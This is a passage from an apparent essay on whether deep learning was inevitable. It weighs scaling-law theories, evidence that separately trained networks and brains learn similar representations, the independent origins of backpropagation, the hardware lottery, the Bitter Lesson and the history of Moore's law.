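The fact that humans wrote the text matters little to whether others would have found deep learning, because the statistical patterns of English existed before anyone built a language model.

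### The verdict on the second test

The scaling law passes this test in part. Theorists have derived a power law from the dimension of the data, the frequency of skills, crowded features and sampling error. Because so many theories predict the same shape, getting it right is weak evidence for any of them, and they have to be judged by the exponents they predict. Only the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues has predicted an exponent on real text without adjustment, and it did so for one resource over a short range. Dębowski found no derivation for compute, the resource that companies use to budget and forecasters use to extrapolate.

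The premises of these theories are more informative than their success so far. They include smooth functions, sampling noise, high-dimensional geometry and the statistics of text, none of which is peculiar to transformers or to one company's methods. That favours the discovery view and makes it less surprising that exponents have been so hard to change. But the theories also make assumptions about the learner, and these leave room for the invention view. A network that represented its data in fewer dimensions, or learned the structure of language before it was detectable from pairs of words, would not follow the predicted exponent, and nobody has proved that such a network is impossible.

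AI forecasters still have no theory that predicts where the trend will break, so when they extend a compute curve to a model ten times larger than any before it, they are relying on the curve's past record.

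## Do separately trained networks, and brains, learn the same things?

Two networks can have the same loss but make their predictions in quite different ways, so scaling curves don't show whether they have learned the same things. Researchers have to look inside the networks to apply the third test, whether independent systems arrive at the same result. They can also compare networks with brains, which AI companies didn't design.

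### How to compare two networks

A layer's representation of a photograph is the list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that the layer produces for it. After training, inputs that the network should treat similarly, such as two pictures of beagles, usually have similar representations.

Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents as alike. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the tenth number in one network has no particular connection with the tenth in the other. Suppose we give seven photographs of animals to an image network and their captions to a language model. The beagle's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the cat in the image network, and the cat and the hamster in the language model. One neighbour out of two matches, so the beagle's score is 0.5. The average over all seven animals is the nearest-neighbour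 score for this pair of networks.

A perfect match scores 1. Two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of pictures. That is 0.33 in this example, but only 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures.

The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of inputs. For each network, the researcher makes a table of how similar each input is to every other, then calculates how closely the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA also depends on distances, so it can fall if one network spreads the inputs out unevenly, even when every input keeps the same neighbours.

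### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that networks converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things, and the paper compares photographs and sentences to those shadows.

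In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another, with one small trainable layer in between. The combination worked well even when one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. Early layers were easier to swap than late ones.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks that differed in architecture, training objective and training data. They grouped the networks by how many standard visual tasks each could do, then measured how similarly the networks in each group represented images. The most capable networks represented images in much the same way, while the weak ones varied much more.

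Huh and colleagues' harder test compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better its nearest neighbours matched those in the image networks. The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

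"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes three reasons why separately trained networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks.

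They also worked out an idealized case. For one common family of training methods, the best representation makes the similarity of two things, a and b, equal (up to a constant) to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If dogs and leads appear together ten times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 10, whether we count photographs or sentences. An image network and a language model would then learn the same similarities. The argument assumes that each event has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data aren't like that, since a photograph can't convey a belief in freedom of speech and a caption can't describe everything about a solar eclipse.

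### Which part of the claim survived

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons, unrelated to learning, why larger models can look more alike. First, when networks represent each picture as a long list of numbers and are compared on only a few pictures, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best score, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

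To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles. They then counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with its nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

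*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction may remove too much. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the correction in effect subtracts the highest chance level, even if the best match was between other layers. In one family of language models, similarity rose with model size before the correction (a trend of 0.68) and fell after it (−0.85). That family had only three sizes, so neither figure means much by itself. But when Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, the correction didn't change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

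Their study also found that, in another family, changing only how the numbers were normalized before comparing middle layers turned the trends for both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score from strongly positive to strongly negative. Trends this sensitive to a technical choice are a weak basis for anyone's claims about whether all networks are converging.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the overall arrangement in another way. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that two networks shared. The overlap generally grew with model size, even after the shuffling correction. It shrank when they also required the links to have similar lengths. When a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a shared link's weight by about 60 per cent, the score fell to 35 per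 cent of its original value. The overlap grew less with model size as the requirement got stricter. Shi and colleagues later found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join nearest neighbours, so the measure adds little to the nearest-neighbour score.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the nearest-neighbour result weakens when the collection of pictures is enlarged. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two networks can agree on it for lack of alternatives. Among 15 million, the image network's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

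Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall comes from a stricter test, since ten neighbours are a much smaller share of 15 million pictures than of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score held steady. But even with a small, fixed number of neighbours, pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The disagreement about fine detail is therefore mostly between image networks and language models.

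Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer match image networks more closely. Longer captions improved the match up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, but it remained well below the match between two image networks.

The evidence still supports agreement about broad categories. Image networks and language models both represent a car as more like a lorry than like a dog, even though they were trained on entirely different kinds of data. The evidence that they are converging on the same representation is weak. These findings fit Rao's version of the discovery view better than that of Huh and colleagues, because Rao expected different kinds of data to produce different kinds of intelligence.

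### Comparing networks with brains

The edge detector is the clearest case of a feature that both networks and animals develop. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each respond to edges at a particular angle. Image networks develop very similar detectors in their first layer during training. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained them without a deep network, using a program that searched for a way to describe patches of natural scenes with only a few elements at a time.

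These researchers all knew about the cells in cats, and early designers of image networks borrowed an idea from the cortex, that each node should respond to a small patch of the picture. But nobody programmed in the edge detectors. The networks learned them from images, and the cats had seen none of the same images. Edges are a very basic feature, though, so finding edge detectors in both networks and brains doesn't show whether the two also represent faces or sentences in similar ways.

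To compare more advanced features, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to people in a brain scanner. They fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the numbers the network computes from the picture, and test it on pictures they left out of the fit. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Most such studies used finished networks that differed in several ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of one image network, varying its size, the length of training and the type of image (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*). They then used the networks to predict two kinds of brain recording. Averaged over the brain, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. At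 the best point it reached 0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation there. Brain recordings are noisy, so no model could account for all of it. Early layers best predicted the first areas of the brain to process a picture, and later layers tended to match areas further along.

The score rose slightly with size, from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical networks on 10 million images each: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain than an untrained network. The one trained on everyday photographs came closest, but the others partly matched the early visual areas. The researchers suggest that simple statistics common to all these images are enough to get the early stages started.

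Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King reported in 2022 that language models partially converge with the brains of people reading sentences. In 2025 Adrien Doerig and colleagues found that language models' representations of picture captions matched activity in the higher visual areas of people's brains as they looked at the pictures.

Critics have several objections to these scores. The formula has a separate weight for each of the network's numbers, often thousands, and such a flexible fit can produce a good score for a network that works nothing like a brain. Gröger and colleagues cite studies that found this problem, and others in which the model that looked most brain-like depended on the choice of measure. Choosing the best of many layers inflates brain scores, as it does comparisons between networks. Even a sound score shows only that the network contains information that can be used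 to predict brain activity. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth have suggested that language models match the brain because their representations are useful for many purposes, rather than because the brain also learns by predicting words.

Another problem with the evidence from language is that people wrote the training text, so a language model that resembles a human brain may have picked up the resemblance from human writing. The same is true to a lesser degree of everyday photographs, since people choose what to photograph. The networks trained on cells and satellite images scored lower than the language models, but they are therefore better evidence that separate systems learn the same things independently.

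### A shared world, shared data or shared design

Huh and colleagues think that networks agree because they learn about the same world. The networks might also agree because developers train them on the same web pages, or because they have similar architectures and training methods. Experimenters can test these explanations by changing the data, architecture or training method one at a time.

| Change | If a shared world is the cause | If shared data are the cause | If shared design and training are the cause |
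|---|---|---|---|
| Train on separate collections about the same things | Similarity stays | Similarity falls | Similarity stays |
| Train on data about unrelated things | Similarity falls | Similarity falls | Similarity stays |
| Keep the data and change the design or training method | Similarity stays | Similarity stays | Similarity falls |
| Compare networks before any training | Little similarity | Little similarity | High similarity |

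Li, Vu and colleagues ran a small version of the first experiment in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025). They trained pairs of image networks and pairs of small language models on datasets whose overlap ranged from zero to 100 per cent. In nearly every setting, the more data a pair shared, the more alike the two networks became, so shared data are at least part of the cause of the similarity. However, the two datasets always came from the same original collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups gather their data independently.

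Li and colleagues also made pictures that each contained a coloured digit and a shape. They trained pairs of networks on the same pictures but with different labels, so one network might have to name the digit and the other the shape. The networks were more alike when their labels had more in common. The task therefore affects what a network learns, even when the data are the same. All of these networks were small, and the two in each pair had the same architecture.

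Raugel and colleagues' study of everyday, satellite and cell images comes closest to the second experiment, but they compared each network with the brain, not with the other networks.

For the third, the 78 image networks are some evidence against design as the main cause, since they agreed despite their different architectures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in language models, where architecture family was a better predictor of which models resembled each other than developer or data source. Neither result is conclusive, because developers who use similar architectures often use similar data and objectives too.

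Controlled experiments on small networks show that details of training can prevent networks from learning the same representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes networks for recognizing handwritten digits that had different training histories. After up to 50,000 further updates on common training, their accuracy matched but their representations still differed. Shi and colleagues found a simpler case, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Doubling one of the network's internal numbers and halving the weight applied to it leaves the output unchanged, so the data cannot determine the distances between its internal representations. With the simplest training method, none of 48 pairs of identical networks had matching distances or neighbours, however much data they were trained on. When the researchers added a standard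 penalty on large parameters, the pairs reliably matched once they had about 4,000 examples.

Studies disagree about how similar untrained networks are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), using another measure, found almost no similarity between untrained networks. In the brain study, the untrained network had a third of the score it reached after training. A high CKA score between two transformers should therefore be compared with the score for untrained ones before it is treated as evidence of anything they learned.

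A decisive experiment would vary the data source, the subject matter and the architecture independently, in models large enough to be interesting. This is difficult because completely separate training data are unattainable at the scale of today's largest models, according to *Displacement Geometry*. *Displacement Geometry* calls it an open question whether models agree because they share data or because their data describe the same world. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by training modest models on English and Chinese books from before the two literatures had much contact. But humans wrote all of those books, so agreement might reflect how people think as much as what the world is like.

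### What this adds to the third test

Edge detectors pass the test because cats, image networks and a different kind of program all developed them, and the structure of natural images is by far the best explanation. The broad agreement between image networks and language models is also some evidence, because pictures and text are such different inputs, although many of them come from the same websites.

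Agreement among today's language models is much weaker evidence. Koepke and colleagues found that six models from different families ranked the similarities between captions in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But most such models are transformers trained on much of the same web text, so the six are far from independent pieces of evidence. Their agreement does suggest that if OpenAI or Google DeepMind had never existed, another company with the same text and a similar design would have built a model that learned much the same things. That supports the discovery view for histories missing only one of those companies, but the comparisons are little evidence of what models would have learned without the Web or the transformer.

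These findings also concern only what a network learns once somebody trains it. The evidence on whether people would have built and trained such networks without today's companies comes from the history of research.

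## Historical cases: was deep learning bound to be found?

If two people make the same discovery independently, the world would have had it even if one of them had not made it. For a century, sociologists have used such cases to argue that discoveries happen when the conditions are right, regardless of who makes them. The argument works better for some parts of deep learning than for others.

### Multiple discovery

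In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. *Simultaneous Invention* repeats their example of sunspots, which four astronomers in four countries discovered in 1611. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking, given railways and electric motors, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, their answer was yes, if the preconditions are in place.

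The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He had collected about 260 cases and argued that multiple discovery is normal and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until others rediscovered them.

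Two years later, Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) that a discovery is inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, one of which is that enough capable people are trying. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If funders support only one group, they may get no solution for a long time.

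Lists of multiples also can't show how common multiples are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that covered whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, separate teams worked out the structures of 2.9 per cent of proteins at the same time.

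Suppose somebody abandons an idea, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that someone else will publish it. The chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is

0.97^20 ≈ 54 per cent

so most ordinary papers are far from inevitable. Important problems attract more people, though. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes in twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge would survive the loss of any one discoverer, while many of the twigs would not. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them beforehand. Neural networks were in that position for much of their history.

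Another objection is that the lists count things that are only loosely similar. The law professor Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by separate teams at nearly the same time. Critics writing on IPWatchdog (2011) compared him to a scientist who reports 33 experiments, four of which other people repeat without success.

Computer counts of simultaneous discoveries haven't settled the matter. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citations to find papers that had each displaced the same earlier work, and concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples. They used a measure called the disruption index, which *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects as invalid. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that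 the index can hide simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites another. *Is Science Inevitable?* also includes a poor example, treating Rosalind Franklin's work on the double helix as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although they had used her data.

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter standard for judging claims that others had anticipated John Maynard Keynes. According to *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, he asked whether the idea was the "central message" of the earlier work, and on that basis he rejected two well-known candidates. The origins of backpropagation look very different under this standard.

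### The many origins of backpropagation

Training a network requires calculating how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. A program could change one parameter at a time and run the network again, but a network with a billion parameters would then need a billion extra runs for a single update. Backpropagation calculates all of these effects with one run forwards and one calculation backwards, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Suppose a small rise in node B raises the loss by twice as much, and a small rise in node A, one layer earlier, raises B by three times as much. A small rise in A then raises the loss, through B, by 2 × 3 = 6 times as much. The program keeps the result for each node and reuses it for the layer before. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that the whole calculation typically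 takes two or three times as much computation as running the function once, however many parameters there are. Nobody could train a large network by today's methods without this shortcut.

*Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls the broader technique, automatic differentiation, perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature. The mathematician Andreas Griewank collected many of the stories in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, told him that the idea had come to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Linnainmaa wanted to know how small rounding errors add up in a long calculation. Griewank found the method himself in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose slopes took much more computation than the function itself.

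| Who | When | Purpose | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and other control theorists | Early 1960s | Finding the best way to steer a system over time | The earliest versions, from one community that shared its work |
| Ostrowski | Mid-1960s, published 1971 | Models of chemical processes | Apparently |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | Rounding errors | Apparently |
| Paul Werbos | 1971–74, applied to neural networks by about 1981 | Prediction and neural networks | Partly, since control theorists already had a close relative |
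| Bert Speelpenning | 1980 | Automatic generation of computer code | Apparently |
| David Rumelhart | 1982, published 1986 | Neural networks as models of the mind | Yes, by his colleagues' account |
| David Parker | 1985 | Neural networks | Yes, with respect to Rumelhart's group |
| Andreas Griewank | 1987 | Optimization | Yes, by his own account |

Most of the evidence for independence comes from the inventors themselves, who have little reason to lie about it. Geoffrey Hinton, who published the famous 1986 paper with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, wrote in a reply reported by Synced (2020) that Rumelhart had invented the method "long after people in other fields had invented it", and that they had not known this history. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery. The inventors' different purposes are better evidence, because someone studying rounding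 errors in Helsinki was unlikely to be copying a control theorist.

By Patinkin's standard, most of these people did not discover how to train neural networks. Linnainmaa's central message was about rounding errors, and he did not promote his method as an efficient way to compute slopes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), dates the method's first use in neural networks to Werbos in 1981, with related work by Parker and Yann LeCun in 1985. Even by this standard, several people reached the same specific idea within a few years.

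The timing of backpropagation's discovery is harder to call inevitable. Liu argues in *backstory of backpropagation* that control theorists of the 1950s were one slight generalization away from it, yet the first generation of neural network researchers missed it. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the best-known early networks, tried to pass errors backwards in 1962 using rules of thumb. His artificial neurons were either on or off, so a small change in a parameter usually left the output unchanged and gave no slope to follow. Liu's guesses at why researchers missed backpropagation include bad luck and the belief that real neurons are also either on or off. The wait lasted about twenty years, even though capable people were working on the problem and most of the mathematics was available.

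Publication did not guarantee that backpropagation would survive, either. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a recollection that machine learning researchers lost interest in it when a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on handwritten digits. The field then spent much of the next decade on other things. Merton thought that repeated discovery protects an idea from being overlooked, and backpropagation was at risk of being overlooked more than once.

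### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers had also seen predictable improvement long before OpenAI published its scaling laws. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted curves in which a classifier's error fell towards a floor as a power of the number of training examples. They wanted to use small training sets to predict which designs were worth training on the full dataset. AI companies now use scaling laws for the same purpose. Cortes's co-authors included Vladimir Vapnik, who later dismissed deep learning as mere invention. In 1999 Lewis Frey and Douglas Fisher reported that power laws also described the performance of decision trees, which sort examples by asking a series of questions and have little in common with neural networks.

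In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, far more than usual, and accuracy kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. They suggested that researchers might do better to collect more text than to refine their algorithms.

These findings were fairly independent, because different communities made them with different methods for different practical reasons, but the later ones were connected. In 2015 a team at Baidu found that its speech recognition errors fell by about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in training data. Two of its members, Sharan Narang and Gregory Diamos, later worked with Hestness on the 2017 Baidu study. Dario Amodei, the speech paper's lead author, moved to OpenAI and co-wrote Kaplan's 2020 study,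 which cited the Baidu results. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT, who published a joint formula for data and model size four months before Kaplan's team, had also read the Baidu results.

The pattern was therefore easy to see for anyone who plotted the right graph, and several people did. Baidu put a paper on it online in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of the scaling laws as "one giant secret". OpenAI added compute to the relationship, extended it over a much wider range, and spent money on the assumption that it would continue. The history of multiple independent discoveries gives much less support to the idea that somebody else would have decided to spend that money at the same time.

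### The case for contingency

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) makes the best-known argument that deep learning could easily have gone differently. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks by 1989, but most of the field took such networks seriously only after 2012. Ordinary processors perform a few operations at a time, whereas a neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, suit this work because they have to do the same calculation for millions of pixels.

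Graphics chips could greatly reduce the hardware needed to train a large network. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections, which learned to recognize cats in video stills. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of about that size on three machines with graphics chips. Hardware also contributed to the transformer. Schmidhuber had described networks with learned "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, but akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, credits the 2017 version with a particular combination of parts, including calculations arranged to suit the chips.

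The best reply is that graphics chips affected when deep learning succeeded more than whether it did. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported that a graphics chip trained some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, they would need about six doublings, or twelve years, to catch up. Engineers at Intel, which sold ordinary processors, argued in 2010 that with carefully written software the average gap was only about 2.5 times, which implies less than three years. These figures are rough, and processors were already improving more slowly by then, but the delay without graphics chips seems more likely to have been years than generations. Somebody could also have shortened it by designing a chip for neural networks, as Google did a few years later.

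That reply assumes people would have kept working on neural networks while they waited. Hooker argues that researchers abandon ideas that run badly on the machines they have, and so never learn what those ideas could do. A method that ran badly on the hardware of 2012 may now have no research team, no software and no measurements of how its performance scales.

The other piece of luck is text, the data that chatbots depend on. It happens to be easy to predict, and people had already put vast amounts of it online for other reasons. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had spent at least ten years training networks to predict what happens next in a video, hoping that they would learn how the world works. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text instead. A model can give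 a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame.

But the games industry and the Web would both have existed without OpenAI or any other AI company. These two pieces of luck count against the claim that deep learning would have appeared in any technological civilization by the 2020s, but hardly against the claim that it would have appeared in ours.

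In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to trace AI research from the 1950s to 2021. By their account, funders gave large grants with little oversight until the late 1980s, and rival schools argued about what thinking was. When the results disappointed funders, the United States government pushed the field towards benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a score for predictive accuracy. Benchmarks let newcomers contribute quickly and showed funders what they were getting. The scores did not reflect whether a system could explain its answers or how little data or energy it used.

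Deep learning did extremely well under those rules. In the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, a network trained on two gaming graphics cards got 15 per cent of the photographs wrong by the contest's measure, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology companies then invested heavily in bigger models, other lines of research shrank, and the field became a monoculture. They write that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and better computers.

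A supporter of the discovery view could welcome that sentence, because if no great new idea was necessary, anyone with the data and the computers could have done it. The contest was also open to every method, and a hand-written program that labelled photographs better would have won. Koch and Peterson have a good answer to this second point, which is that even an open contest favours the methods best suited to the task its organizers chose. Their history explains why the field went so far in one direction so quickly. It doesn't show whether another direction would have gone as far, because hardly anyone has spent as much money on one.

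### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, made the classic case for inevitability in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs.

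Sutton's examples come from several fields. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from games a program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep learning, which used even less built-in knowledge, later beat those statistical methods. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

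This is better evidence than a list of independent discoveries, because people repeatedly bet against the pattern and lost. It also explains how deep learning could survive its years out of favour. As computers got cheaper, so did trying it again, and the field didn't depend on any particular believer.

Sutton chose his examples after seeing who had won, though, and his lesson implies only that some method that uses a lot of computation will succeed, not that it will be a neural network, let alone a transformer. As Hooker argues, which methods can use more computation depends on what the available chips do well. The winning systems also still use human knowledge. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and the exponents for molecular forces improved when designers built in rotational symmetry.

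Sutton attributes the lesson to the steadily falling cost of computation, which for most of those seventy years was known as Moore's law.

### How the chip industry kept Moore's law going

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year. From only a few data points, he predicted that the number would rise from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975, which is ten doublings. In 1975 he raised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. The trend then roughly held for about four decades.

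Physics left room for transistors to shrink, but it didn't set the two-year pace of Moore's law. Moore's graph plots progress against calendar time, but chips improve only because people work on them. Transistors of that time were vastly larger than atoms, and smaller ones were cheaper, faster and used less power, so there was always a reason to make the next generation.

The industry set the timing. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines to print the patterns, as well as new chemicals, masks and test equipment, all made by dozens of firms. These firms have to be ready at about the same time, because a supplier that finishes two years early has no customers and one that finishes two years late holds up everyone else. In the early 1990s American chip companies began to publish a shared roadmap, and by the end of the decade firms from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan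 had joined it. It set out, up to fifteen years ahead, how small each feature would have to be and what every part of the process would have to achieve. Its tables marked in red the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where work was needed. Each company also assumed that its rivals would keep to the schedule, and feared falling behind. Moore came to describe the trend as something of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

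Keeping to the schedule took more and more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip required over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The trend slowed in stages. In the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors stopped reducing their power use proportionally, so raising clock speeds further would have overheated the chips. Intel said in 2015 that the interval between its chip generations had stretched to about two and a half years, and the generation it had planned for 2016 didn't reach large-scale production until 2019. Factories became so expensive that only three companies kept making the most advanced chips. The last edition of the international roadmap in its old form came out in 2016. Engineers have kept improving chips for particular jobs, including AI, but with a wider variety of methods.

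Marcus and Nadella both compared scaling laws to Moore's law, and the comparison is partly right. But a scaling law is a function of compute, while Moore's law is a function of time, so a scaling law would still hold if every AI company stopped spending. Moore's law lacks this kind of persistence, which the fourth test required.

But people experience progress in years. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, cutting the loss by 10 per cent takes

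0.9^(−1/0.05) ≈ 8

times as much compute. To get that improvement every year, a developer would need eight times as much compute each year, and somebody has to pay for it. This part of the trend does work like Moore's law. AI companies have no common roadmap, but their scaling curves do some of the same work, since a company can show its investors what the next tenfold increase should buy, and its chip suppliers can plan for the order. Fear of rivals does much of the rest. The expectation of progress brings in the money that produces the progress, and a loss of confidence could stop both.

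Developers also do some work to keep the loss curve straight. Retuning the settings for larger runs only avoids mistakes, much as physicists seal their containers before testing the gas law. In the later decades of Moore's law, by contrast, chipmakers had to adopt new materials and transistor shapes to keep it going. The loss curve comes closest to needing this kind of invention when fresh text runs short, because developers who have used up the Web have to find or create another source of data.

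### A scaling rule from aerodynamics

Flight offers an example of a scaling rule for machines that needs no maintenance at all. A wing holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. The mass of air it meets each second is proportional to its area S and its speed v, and the downward speed it gives that air is also proportional to v, so lift is proportional to S·v². In level flight, lift equals weight, W. If a flyer keeps the same shape and density but grows, its weight rises as the cube of its length and its wing area only as the square, so S is proportional to W^(2/3). Putting these together gives

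v ∝ W^(1/6)

A flyer ten times as heavy has to fly about 47 per cent faster. A Boeing 747 weighs roughly 500 billion times as much as a fruit fly and should fly about 90 times as fast, which is roughly right. Individual birds and aircraft depart from the line because their wings differ in shape and relative size, which the coefficient allows for. The exponent comes from geometry and Newton's laws, and it applied to birds long before anyone built an aeroplane.

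Loss curves lie somewhere between the flight rule and Moore's law. Like the flight rule, they relate two measurable quantities without reference to dates. But aeronautical engineers can derive the flight rule's exponent of 1/6 from stated assumptions, while nobody can yet derive the exponent for a commercial language model.

### The verdict on the third and fourth tests

Applied to people, the third test gives a strong result for the mathematics and a weaker one for the technology as a whole. Researchers in several fields found backpropagation independently, and a few of them independently applied it to neural networks. Others, using methods as different as decision trees and neural networks, noticed that error falls predictably with more data. Losing any one of these people would have changed very little. From about 2015, however, the main groups shared staff and read each other's papers,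 so their agreement is weak evidence of what isolated groups would have done.

Someone would very likely have developed deep learning without OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, given games, the Web and cheap computing. The date is much less certain. Researchers missed backpropagation for about twenty years, then neglected it for part of another twenty. The invention view is right that the field could have spent longer on other methods. If no company had been willing to bet heavily on scale around 2020, the same models might have arrived five or ten years later, though history supports only a rough estimate.

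The relation between compute and loss passes the fourth test, though there is some doubt about what happens when data run short. The yearly improvement in the best models fails because it depends on continued spending and on researchers continuing to find ways to get more from the same amount of compute.

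## What drove progress, and how forecasts by extrapolation have fared

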